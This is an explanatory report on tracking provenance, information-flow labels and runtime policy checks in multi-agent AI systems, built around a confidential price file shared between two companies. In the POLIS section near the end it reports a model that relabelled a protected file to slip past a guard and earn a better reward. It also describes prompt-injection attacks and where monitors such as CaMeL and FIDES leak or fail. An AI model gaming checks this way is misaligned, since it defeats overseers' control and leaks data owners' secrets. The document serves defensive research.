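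Messages are even harder to trace when they pass through channels that nobody thought to log. A graph of official messages between agents would not have included the message board in OpenAI's software repository. The operating system's record could have shown that the agents were connecting to the repository, but not who wrote each note. Reid and colleagues suggest restricting agents to monitored channels and labeling each shared file with its creator and the evidence it was based on.

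A log entry can also be false. Li and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with the log. In their survey of traces, Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they covered report any protection that would make tampering visible. A common method is to store in each entry a digest of the previous one, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to change every later one to hide the change. This protects an entry after the system has written it, but doesn't help if the entry was false from the start.

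That is the main risk with edges that the model reports about itself. Sequeira and colleagues check whether a value the model claims to have copied from a trusted source appears there, and they search earlier untrusted sources for the same value. These checks catch copying but can miss values calculated from a source. C's bid of 48 euros appears nowhere in A's message, so if C claimed to have thought of the price itself, a search for "48" would find nothing to contradict the claim. Sequeira and colleagues suggest training models to report sources more reliably, or running a separate model that tracks them.

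### Approvals that lose their author or their scope

Langfuse, a tool for recording what AI applications do, has its own agent, which can approve some tool calls automatically, such as calls to tools on a permitted list. Before version 4.18.0, the record of a call did not show whether a person or a rule had approved it. That version added a field that distinguishes approval by a person, authorisation given in the conversation, and automatic approval under a policy. The agent still approves the same calls, but an auditor can now tell which ones a person decided on.

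Retire.js, a program that checks software for known security flaws, had a similar gap. Users could turn off the check that its list of flaws came from the genuine server, but the report did not show whether they had, so anyone who received it later could not know. Newer versions of the report include the setting.

A record must tie each approval to a particular action as well as name the approver. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above $10,000. A trace containing only the words "approved by the buyer" would make this purchase look correct. The entry needs to include the limit in force when the agent closed the deal, the limit the agent had checked, and when it checked.

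### Storage and privacy

A more complete log is more valuable to a thief. The entry for step 4 contains another copy of Alpha's prices, and the agents' recorded reasoning may contain further secrets. Li and colleagues leave low-level details out of their graph and suggest auditing selectively as paths grow longer. But they don't intend the graph to replace the raw logs, so a company that wants to investigate unforeseen problems still has to store the logs.

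Reid and colleagues describe a way to keep some secrets out of the agents' messages. The agents work with placeholders, and separate software inserts the real values only for recipients allowed to see them. B could write "a pump costs [price 1]" without reading the price, and Alpha's trace of the exchange would contain only the placeholder. But C needs the real number to calculate a bid, so the price would still reach Beta's logs.

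### When the agents belong to different companies

Alpha's records end when C receives the message. The edge from step 4 to step 5 is in Beta's records, and Alpha may never learn about the bid. Reid and colleagues list what the companies would need for a joint record: identities that either side can check, a log in which tampering is visible, and each company's signature on the part that covers its own agents. Such a signature is a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify.

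If Alpha signs the entries for steps 1 to 4, Beta signs its entry for step 5, and both refer to A's message by the same number, an auditor can join the two companies' entries and run the backward query from the bid to the price file. But a signature proves only that a company vouched for an entry. Beta could sign a statement that C uses the prices to sell Alpha's pumps when C is in fact doing something else. Alpha could then prove what Beta claimed, which might help in court, but not what C did.

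A verifiable identity links an agent to its principal. It would expose the version in which C secretly works for Gamma, unless Beta had lent Gamma its credentials. It can also show that seemingly independent agents belong to the same person, in which case ten endorsements from them may be worth no more than one. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only around 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

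The companies also need a way to pass on authority. Reid and colleagues' principle is that each delegation should narrow it, and that no agent can hand on more than it has. In the Alpha and Beta example, a chain of signed delegation credentials could contain these grants:

1. The sales manager allows A to send the distributor prices to Beta, for selling Alpha's pumps, until 31 March.
2. A allows B to read the prices and summarise them, but not to send them to anyone outside Alpha.
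3. A allows C to use the prices for selling Alpha's pumps until 31 March, but not to pass them on.

Anyone who receives a request from one of these agents can follow the signatures back to the manager and check that no grant is wider than the one before it. Software can easily compare recipients and dates, but it cannot check the purpose in the same way, because C's bid has the same wording whether C is selling Alpha's pumps or Beta's. C can read the limit in the credential, which makes it harder for Beta to claim that it did not know about it. To find out whether C kept to the limit, Alpha would still need to see C's instructions or the pumps that Beta delivers.

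All this assumes that somebody issues the identities. A marketplace operator can issue them to its members, but no organisation does so for the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this with encrypted websites, which became nearly universal after the service Let's Encrypt began to issue free certificates. They write that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that there is no widely trusted issuer. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw, because nobody has a list of everyone who might rely on them. Existing systems let credentials expire quickly instead, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

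Alpha and Beta also have to agree on who may read the joint record. Alpha won't want Beta to see the whole price file, and Beta won't want Alpha to see how C calculates its bids. Each company could keep its own part and give the other only a signed digest of it. If they later disagree, an arbitrator could read both parts and use the digests to check that neither company has changed its part. Reid and colleagues recommend naming arbitrators and setting standards of evidence in advance. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it can't catch a leak in progress, because that would require someone to have continuous access to both parts. Reid and colleagues suggest that members of a shared marketplace could be required to send monitoring data to its operator, who would then hold sensitive information about every company in it.

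## Can labels follow information through a language model?

Alpha's restriction on its price file has to stay attached to B's three sentences, even though B wrote new text. Computer security has had a method for this, called information-flow control, since Dorothy Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* in 1976. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, works out a label for anything made from it, and checks that label before the data is used in a sensitive action such as sending an email. Wang and colleagues note in their survey of traces that several recent defences for AI agents build on this idea.

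### How labels combine

A label usually has two parts, one that records how secret the data is and one that records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Anything made from two inputs takes the more restrictive value in each part, so combining public and secret data gives secret data, and combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. Denning's lattice, the general form of this rule, is a set of labels ordered from less to more restrictive in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

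A secrecy label can also list who may read the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) combines two such lists by keeping only the names that appear on both. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document and Bob, Carl and Dora another, only Bob and Carl may read a text made from the two. Under the paper's two basic checks, an action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if it is labelled trusted, and a message may go out only if every recipient is on its list of readers.

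Suppose that the label on Alpha's price file lists only Alpha, and that the manager's approval adds Beta.

| Step | Permitted readers | Trusted? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A reads the price file | Alpha | Yes | Passes |
| 2. A asks B for a summary | Alpha | Yes | Passes, because B works for Alpha |
| 3. B answers | Alpha | Yes | Passes, because A works for Alpha |
| 4. A writes to C | Alpha, and Beta once the manager approves | Yes | Passes only after the approval |
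| 5. C enters a bid | Alpha and Beta | No, because the tender came from outside | Fails, because the customer is not a permitted reader and a bid has consequences |

The label survives step 3, where a restriction attached only to the file would have been lost. The check at step 4 also catches two of the four harmful versions. In the first, C is Gamma's agent, and Gamma is not on the list, so the check catches the transfer if the software knows whose agent C is. In the second, the approval comes late, so Beta is not yet on the list at 10:05. The remaining two versions pass step 4 because the label describes the data, and doesn't show that A has permission only to read or what C intends to do with the prices.

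Step 5 fails even in the harmless version. C used the distributor price to calculate the bid, so the bid inherits the price's restriction, even though the price was shared only to sell the pumps. Someone would have to make an exception. Security researchers call the exception declassification if it loosens a secrecy label and endorsement if it marks untrusted data as trusted. A label does not determine who may grant an exception, which is a question of permissions.

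### Why everything soon becomes secret

Software can follow a value from one variable to the next in an ordinary program, but it is hard to tell which parts of a language model's input shaped its output. The safe rule is therefore to give every output the labels of all its inputs.

Suppose one of Alpha's agents has four inputs: a request to plan a trip to a trade fair, the fair's timetable, a list of hotels and the secret price file. The agent writes a hotel booking, a calendar entry and a price sheet for the sales manager. Only the price sheet uses the prices, but the safe rule labels all three secret, and the check blocks the booking. If a second agent reads the calendar entry, everything that agent writes afterwards is labelled secret too. If the first agent had booked the hotel before it opened the price file, the booking would have gone through.

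*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. How fast this happens depends partly on how the agents are connected. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of five agents carrying out tasks of 20 tool calls. They measured the share of calls that introduced secret data or ran with a secret label. When four calls in a task introduced secret data, this share was about five percentage points higher if all messages went through a central agent than if agents were linked directly, because an agent that only passes on a message still picks up the message's label.

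Spreading the work over more agents reduced the share of labelled calls, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But if every agent has a direct link to every other, five agents have 10 links to monitor and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading. The simulation involved no language models and counted labelled calls, not failed tasks, so it provides little evidence of how much work a real company would lose.

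Another remedy is to estimate which inputs an output used. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) do this by measuring attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can influence the output only through attention. But a model can attend to text without using it, and an input that gets very little attention can still determine the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use.

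In calls collected from open-source software, 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Sightline removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, when its threshold was set to miss about 1% of real flows. In a test with an agent, it removed about half. The 1% is an average that holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and an attacker has no reason to make them similar. Misses also add up across calls, so a secret that passes through five model calls, each with an independent 1% chance of dropping the label, arrives unlabelled about 5% of the time.

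### FIDES hides data from the model that plans

Costa and colleagues, all at Microsoft, keep the safe rule but try to keep restricted data out of the model's input. Their system, FIDES, is a planner, the software that decides what an agent's model reads and which tool calls run. Suppose that a user asks an agent to read the latest three emails and to create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

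1. The user's request is trusted and public, so the conversation starts with that label.
2. The agent calls the email tool. FIDES labels the text of the emails untrusted, because anyone can send an email.
3. Adding the emails to the conversation would make all of it untrusted. FIDES stores them in a variable instead and gives the model only the variable's name.
4. The model needs to know whether there is a meeting request. It has a second model, which has no tools, read the variable and answer yes or no.
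5. FIDES reveals this answer to the first model. The answer comes from untrusted text, but a policy can accept it because an attacker can influence only a single yes or no.
6. The second model extracts the date and the participants into another variable, and the first model calls the calendar tool with that variable's name.
7. FIDES replaces the name with the contents, combines the labels and checks the policy. The policy can require that the decision to create an event is trusted while allowing untrusted details in it.

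The first model can also ask to read the emails in full. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later call that requires trusted data. Alpha could use the same method for its prices. A would pass the variable on without reading it, and A's other messages would stay public.

If the labels are correct and every tool call goes through the check, FIDES guarantees that no secret text flows directly into a call that the policy forbids, whatever an attacker writes. But an observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about a secret that led to those choices. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost any public action after the agent has read a secret.

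The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without checks, 152 planted instructions succeeded against an ordinary agent, but with checks, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. This is partly because the researchers labelled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

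The checks also stopped many tasks in runs without any attack:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four settings, completed tasks fell from 84% without security to 50% with FIDES and 42% with security checks but no FIDES. Much of FIDES's loss did not come from the policy, since FIDES completed only 61% of tasks even with the checks switched off, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names. With OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures would remain with any model, because many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is designed to prevent.

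### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, separates control from data more strictly. One model receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task before it receives any untrusted data. A second model reads the untrusted data but can only return values. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks every tool call against the policy.

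For example, a user at Alpha might ask an agent to read an email from Beta and send a quote for the quantity it mentions. The program fetches the email, has the second model extract the number, calculates the quote and sends it to Beta's address on file. A malicious email could change the number but could not add a step that posts the price file elsewhere. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes an extension for several agents, called multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data from tools through separate channels so that data from one agent does not become an instruction to the next.

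The separation gives little protection when the user's request lets the data determine what the system does. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's first model wrote a program that could make whichever tool call the file named. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policy checks off.

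Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. If the program leaves a variable unchanged because of a secret, the variable's value reveals something about the secret but still counts as public. The interpreter also runs inside a loop that retries after a failure, and CaMeL doesn't track that loop. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL has no proof that rules out such gaps.

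With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with each of the two 2026 models tested. It completed about twice as many with the checks off. Garby and colleagues' agent, whose label checks were always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without checks. Their agent has a computer-checked proof covering all its label tracking, and its plans can endorse specific untrusted data. Attacks on it succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file said, the attacker had replaced the file, and the plan had endorsed its contents. Labels can show that a file is untrusted, but not whether a bill in it is genuine.

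*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) reports similar drawbacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. The paper's system, ELBA, has the agent write programs in a language whose rules enforce the policy, and lets the agent read data before deciding on the next step. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

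Every model that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 standard attacks even without label checks, so these attacks can no longer be used to measure what labels add. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case, in which any sub-agent that reads a planted instruction obeys it. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 attacks per model failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. A company whose model already resists ordinary attacks would accept roughly this drop in completed tasks in exchange for protection against better attacks.

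### NeuroTaint infers influence afterwards

The systems above prevent forbidden flows by restricting many harmless ones. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, instead examine a finished trace and estimate which sources influenced which actions. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, looks for three kinds of influence:

- **Paraphrase.** NeuroTaint compares the text of an action with each earlier source. It looks for a unique marker added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, first in the whole source and then in smaller pieces of it.
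- **Decisions.** A web page may cause an agent to send an email without any of the page's text appearing in it. If the first comparison finds nothing, NeuroTaint asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action if the source had contained something neutral.
- **Memory.** NeuroTaint stores labels together with what an agent saves, and restores them when an agent reads the entry days later.

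The second test relies on a model's prediction of what the agent would have done. It also replaces only one source at a time, so it could miss the influence of two sources that support the same action.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content is supposed to reach or influence a sensitive action. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is best.

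| Auditor | Flows found (of 200) | False alarms (of 200) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 0.928 |
| FIDES | 108 | 106 | 0.522 |

The comparison in which FIDES looks no better than guessing doesn't test what FIDES is for. Cai and colleagues scored it as a detector that reports a flow whenever a path leads from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. Many of its false alarms are over-restrictions that the safe rule deliberately accepts. FIDES raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may mean that it was not properly connected to them. The other 52 misses are more informative because they include cases in which information passed through memory into a later session and lost its label.

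NeuroTaint's recall fell from 94% in the main test, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, to 55% with Claude Opus 4.6. Some of this drop probably reflects attacks that the stronger model refused to carry out, since the benchmark counts a flow as present if the scenario was designed to produce one, even if the agent didn't.

An estimate can't guarantee that every flow is caught. NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the flows in scenarios its own developers wrote, and an attacker who knows the method could look for other flows it misses. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per run and delays nobody because it happens afterwards, but by then A has already sent the prices. Alpha can still use the audit to find out whom to contact and which memory entries to delete.

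NeuroTaint also doesn't determine whether a flow is harmful, so Cai and colleagues had a language model review the 203 flows it flagged. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the combined system caught 89.5% of the 200 cases with no false alarms. Tracing influence first gave the reviewer a short list of specific flows to assess.

### Labels that choose what a content checker reads

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, combine labels and content checking before a message goes out. Their system, FlowSeal, protects the private records that a personal assistant handles:

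1. The owner or the software registers each sensitive record, with a label for whose it is and who may receive it.
2. Ordinary code between the agent and its tools notes which records the agent has read.
3. When the agent tries to send or share something, the code looks up the recipient. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks messages to banned ones.
4. For any other recipient, a separate language model compares the message with the records the agent has read. It answers only "safe" or "blocked".

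A message-level classifier cannot determine from "Distributors pay 40 euros" whether the price is confidential. FlowSeal's checker would receive Alpha's price file along with the message. It doesn't receive the conversation, so the arguments an outsider uses to talk the agent into sharing something don't reach the checker. The agent can't skip the check because the code runs it on every outgoing call.

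Shim and colleagues varied the parts of the system and tested each version against one of three new attacks they had designed. They measured usefulness separately, on requests that needed no private information.

| Version | Protected items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions to the agent only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Labels, with every message to an unknown recipient blocked | 1.3% | 0% |
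| Labels, with every message to an unknown recipient allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Labels and content checker | 0.5% | 72.4% |

In the second row, using labels alone meant treating every message as a possible leak, so the agent could do nothing useful for people it didn't know. Adding the content checker let the agent do most of that work with almost no increase in leaks. Against the other two attacks, the leak rates were 2.3% and 2.2% with FlowSeal, compared with 75.6% and 43.8% with written instructions alone.

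FlowSeal may be less useful in practice than the harmless tasks suggest. In another test, the requester had a legitimate need for private records and the owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal's agents passed on only 33% of the information, compared with 61% to 86% under four other defences, mainly because they asked the owner less often. The formal guarantee also doesn't cover errors by the checker, a language model that sometimes misses a paraphrase. FIDES also checks its policy in ordinary code, although Shim and colleagues write that it leaves enforcement to the language model. They didn't test FlowSeal against FIDES.

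### Untracked channels and permitted pieces

A label protects data only as long as the software handling the data keeps it attached. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the message board at OpenAI partly to the software repository's shared storage, which connected runs that should have been isolated. Labels inside each run would not have helped unless the repository had stored them with every entry and checked them before releasing it. Similarly, once C has Alpha's prices, the label protects them only if Beta's systems keep and enforce it.

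Labels can also be correct at every step and still allow harm. In the example from Patil and colleagues, three agents each hold a table that is harmless by itself. If the person asking may read each table, they are on all three lists of readers and therefore on the list for the combination. The join of the three labels also treats the combination as harmless, although the tables together reveal that John is monitoring himself for a heart condition. Shim and colleagues likewise warn that one protected fact could leak through several messages that each pass their checker.

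A company could give the combination a stricter label, but only if someone foresaw that it was sensitive. The software would also need a record of which pieces the recipient already has. GAAP, a system covered in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Such a history could help against one recipient who collects the pieces over several weeks, but not against three recipients who each ask for one piece and combine them elsewhere.

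## How does tracking permissions and restrictions catch what each step allows?

The label on Alpha's prices lists the companies that may read them, but the sales manager's rule also depends on whether A may share the prices and whether the approval came first. The policy state is the current record of the restrictions, permissions and approvals that apply to a task and its data. A monitor can check each step against this record before the step runs.

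The record usually exists in several copies. The root policy is the restriction set by someone with the authority to set it, here the sales manager's rule. The visible policy is the copy that a step consults, such as a line in A's instructions or a field stored with B's summary. Suppose Alpha's software marks every new document "may be shared" by default, including B's summary. The summary's visible policy then lets A send it to Beta, but the root policy still forbids this until the manager approves.

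### How a restriction gets lost

An agent that works for hours accumulates more text than its model can read at once, so the software around it periodically replaces older text with a summary. Developers call this compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how compaction affects whether agents follow rules. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then did other work, and then got a request that would break the rule. As long as the rule stayed in the input, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Agents that had never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs, so compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

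Whether an agent followed the rule depended mostly on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke it in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek-V4's, though each figure comes from only 15 runs. In another test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out, and in none when Chen put it back. So an agent that reliably follows rules may still break one because another agent's summary omitted it.

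Chen's summaries were very short, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the summaries were lengthened from 15 words to 300. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, a 2026 paper, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints. The summaries kept about 81% of the constraints, but they dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can work out what to build from the half-finished program, but not what the user has forbidden.

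Restrictions can also be lost when software merges an agent's stored memories. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes tests of such software. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, a claim survived the merger but the limits on its use did not. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

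Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call such losses constraint drift. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" (the login code) turns into "clean up irrelevant files".

Chen copied the rule word for word back into the input after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero and added about 47 tokens (short pieces of text), but the fix still relied on the model to obey the rule. Software can instead keep the policy state outside the prompt and enforce the policy at every transfer. Li, Ma and colleagues tried a simple version on the 4,979 traces of the AgentLeak benchmark. A filter on final outputs reduced leaks in those outputs from 27.2% to 2.9% of traces, but private data still leaked somewhere in 68.8% of traces. Also checking memory writes and messages between agents reduced that total to 5.7%. The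 test replayed old traces, so the agents could not react to a removed passage by, for example, asking for it again.

### Only a recognised act may widen a permission

If copies can lose restrictions, the monitor needs a rule for when a permission may legitimately widen. Under the usual rule, copying, summarising, relabelling or delegating can preserve or narrow a permission but never widen it. Only an act that the policy allows for this purpose can widen it, such as the manager's approval or an authorised sanitisation, in which someone removes the sensitive content in a way the owner has accepted.

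*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) enforces this rule in software that sits between an agent and its tools. In the paper's example, an agent reads a salary file, downloads public figures, summarises both and emails the summary. The agent may use each of these tools, but the salaries must not leave the company. ChainCaps gives every piece of data a list of permitted destinations. When data is combined, the result keeps only the destinations that all the lists share, as with FIDES's lists of readers. The agent can therefore display the summary but not email it. To add a destination, someone has to issue a signed token that works once, for that data and destination.

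Without such a token, no sequence of steps can send data to a destination that one of its sources ruled out, because each step can only remove allowed destinations. The proof assumes that the lists are correct and that all data passes through the software. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 25% to 68% of the time without ChainCaps and at most 4.8% with it. The agents still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks.

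An approval can also change after an agent has checked it, as when the buyer lowered the spending limit during the negotiation. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) proposes checking authority when an action takes effect rather than when the agent plans it.

An agent can also accidentally use one approval several times, for example when it retries a step or restarts after a crash. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend storing approvals outside the prompt, along with the number of times an agent has used each one.

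*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes how widening a permission can break legitimate work when permissions can be used up. Suppose agent A has two single-use permissions, one to write to Beta and one to write to a freight company, and the software uses up the first one that fits. A writes to the freight company and then to Beta, and both messages go out. If the manager had widened the first permission to cover any business partner, the message to the freight company would have used it up. The software would then have blocked the message to Beta, because the remaining permission covers only the freight company.

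### Policies that take the path into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. A policy is a function with four inputs:

policy(agent, path so far, proposed step, shared state) → a score from 0 to 1

The path contains the steps the agent has completed. The shared state holds facts about other agents, such as which ones have opened confidential data. The score is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule, and software computes it before the step runs.

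Ordinary access control is the special case of a policy that ignores the path and the shared state. It returns 0 if the agent may perform this type of action and 1 otherwise. An agent that may read a database and send email can therefore leak the database, because access control returns 0 at both steps. Written instructions make bad paths less likely but don't check any of them, so they are not a policy in this sense.

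For step 4 of the Alpha and Beta example, in which A sends the prices to C, the four harmful versions need different inputs:

| Harmful version | What reveals the breach at step 4 |
|---|---|
| C works for Gamma | The shared state, if it records which company each agent works for |
| The approval comes at 10:10 | The path, which contains no approval before 10:05 |
| A may read the prices but not share them | A's permissions, and the path, which shows that the message is based on the price file |
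| C will use the prices to sell Beta's own pumps | Nothing, because C's instructions are stored at Beta |

Access control alone would catch the third version only if A had no permission to send messages outside Alpha at all.

Some breaches don't appear in any single agent's path. Kaptein and colleagues describe a bank where one agent advises clients, another trades, and a rule separates them so that confidential deals don't influence trading. The advising agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to the trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, and only the shared state connects the two.

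For most rules, the software can keep a few values, such as the highest secrecy level so far and whether a person has approved, and update them as the agent works. This way it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step.

Rules about order are common in practice. *FAVA* (2026) examined open-source agent projects and found such rules in 90% of them, for example "do not commit before running tests". *LEANGUARD* (2026) expresses them with three operators:

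- "previous": a condition held at the last relevant event.
- "once": an event has happened at some point.
- "since": a condition has held continuously after an event.

For Alpha, the rule "the manager has approved once" is too weak, because it remains true even if the manager later withdraws the approval. The rule should be "the manager has approved and has not withdrawn the approval since".

How well these rules work depends on the log. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats reliable provenance and suitable logging as prerequisites for them. Shah and Kathrotia describe a replay of existing agent traces whose logs fell short, rarely including approvals and never including times. General rules still caught most of the attacks but flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

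When several policies apply to a step, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores p₁, p₂ and so on into the chance that the step breaks at least one, calculated as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… Ten policies that each give a score of 0.1 combine to 0.65, which could stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats violations as independent, although a step that breaks one rule about secret data will often break another. These problems mostly disappear if policies return only yes or no, as the researchers expect most to do. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

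### Combining the restrictions of two agents

When one agent delegates to another, two sets of permissions apply to the same task. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define how to combine them. Suppose A delegates part of its work to B:

| | A | B | B working for A | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read files, write files, send email | Read files, send email, run code | Read files, send email | Keep what both have |
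| Data | Prices, customer list | Prices, staff records | Prices | Keep what both have |
| Budget | 10 euros | 6 euros | 6 euros | Take the smaller |
| Human approval | Not required | Required | Required | Required if either requires it |
| Must be in the log | Recipient | Sources | Recipient and sources | Add up |

The combined state is never more permissive than either agent's own state, so A cannot escape a restriction by delegating. It is also no stricter than necessary, because any state that respects both agents' limits must exclude running code, stay within 6 euros and require approval. The same reasoning applies to the other rows. In a longer chain of agents, combining the states in any order gives the same result.

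Taking the smaller budget does not prevent overspending when an agent delegates to several others at once. If A has 10 euros left and three workers each have a limit of 6, together they could spend 18. The algebra therefore also requires A to reserve a share for each worker. The shares plus A's own spending can total at most 10 euros.

Keeping only the tools that both agents share prevents the confused-deputy problem, but it also rules out a sensible arrangement in which a planner without dangerous tools delegates to specialists that have them. A company that wants this arrangement would have to give the planner permissions it never uses itself, or treat some delegations as widening authority.

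Tripathi and colleagues compared their system with ordinary role permissions and lists of allowed tools on 1,936 actions, 842 of which broke a policy. Their system intervened in 94.8% of the violations, compared with 67.1% for ordinary controls. Interventions included refusals, redirections and requests for approval. Their system also interfered with 4.2% of permitted actions, compared with 2.1% for ordinary controls, and task completion was 86.9% rather than 90.7%. Delegation weakened the security level in 31 of 188 cases under ordinary controls and in none under their system.

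Most of the 44 violations that got through involved wrong or missing facts, such as a mislabelled document or outdated information about a service. The algebra is guaranteed to combine the rules and facts it receives correctly, but those rules and facts may themselves be wrong.

### The POLIS experiment

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests what happens when the root policy and the visible policy differ. The experiment is part of POLIS, a research programme on rules for systems of AI agents. Its two organisations are also called Alpha and Beta. Agent A plans the work and holds a confidential file belonging to Alpha. Agent B is a specialist at Alpha, and agent C is a specialist at Beta. The file may go to Beta only with approval or after authorised sanitisation.

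A could take up to six actions, including doing the task, delegating it, altering the file, asking for approval and refusing. Sending the work to C earned 10 points, or 9 with approval. Keeping it inside Alpha earned 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, depending on the scenario. Breaking the rule therefore earned at most one point more than asking for approval.

There were four types of scenario:

- A could finish the task safely inside Alpha.
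- The better-paid route to C directly broke the rule.
- An ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, could make the visible policy allow the transfer while the root policy still forbade it.
- The root policy allowed a transfer after sanitisation.

With six fields of work, such as law and finance, and four payoffs for the internal route, this made 96 scenarios. Four models ran each scenario under six treatments, for 384 runs per treatment. Ordinary code, not a language model, determined whether a transfer took effect and whether it broke the rule.

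| Treatment | What A read about the rule | Runs with a violation (of 384) | Tasks completed without a violation (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Nothing | 46 | 332 |
| Short instruction | A brief rule about sharing between organisations | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed instruction | Also that summaries, translations and new labels don't remove a restriction | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed instruction with provenance | Also the file's original restriction | 7 | 359 |
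| Guard that checks the visible policy | That a guard checks the visible policy | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks provenance | That a guard checks the file's origin, and that ordinary changes keep the restriction | 0 | 367 |

Without rules, the violation rate rose from 0% when the internal route paid 10 points to 20.8% when it paid 2.

All 22 violations under the visible-policy guard happened in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file could loosen the visible policy. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 recognised that the policy blocked the better-paid route, relabelled the file and delegated the task to C. The field that the guard checked now allowed the transfer. The prompt contained no instruction to look for a loophole. The provenance guard checked the original restriction and whether an approval or an authorised sanitisation had changed it, so relabelling the file did not lift the restriction.

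There were 96 matched cases of this type, in which the same model faced the same scenario under each guard. The visible-policy guard let through 22 violations and the provenance guard none. The paper's p-value follows from a short calculation:

1. In 74 cases, neither guard let a violation through, so these cases favour neither guard.
2. In the other 22, only the visible-policy guard did.
3. If the guards were equally good, each of the 22 cases would be as likely to favour one guard as the other, like a coin flip.
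4. The chance that all 22 favour the provenance guard is then 2^−22.
5. The test also counts the opposite extreme, in which all 22 favour the visible-policy guard. This doubles the probability to 2^−21, or about 1 in 2.1 million (p = 4.77 × 10^−7).

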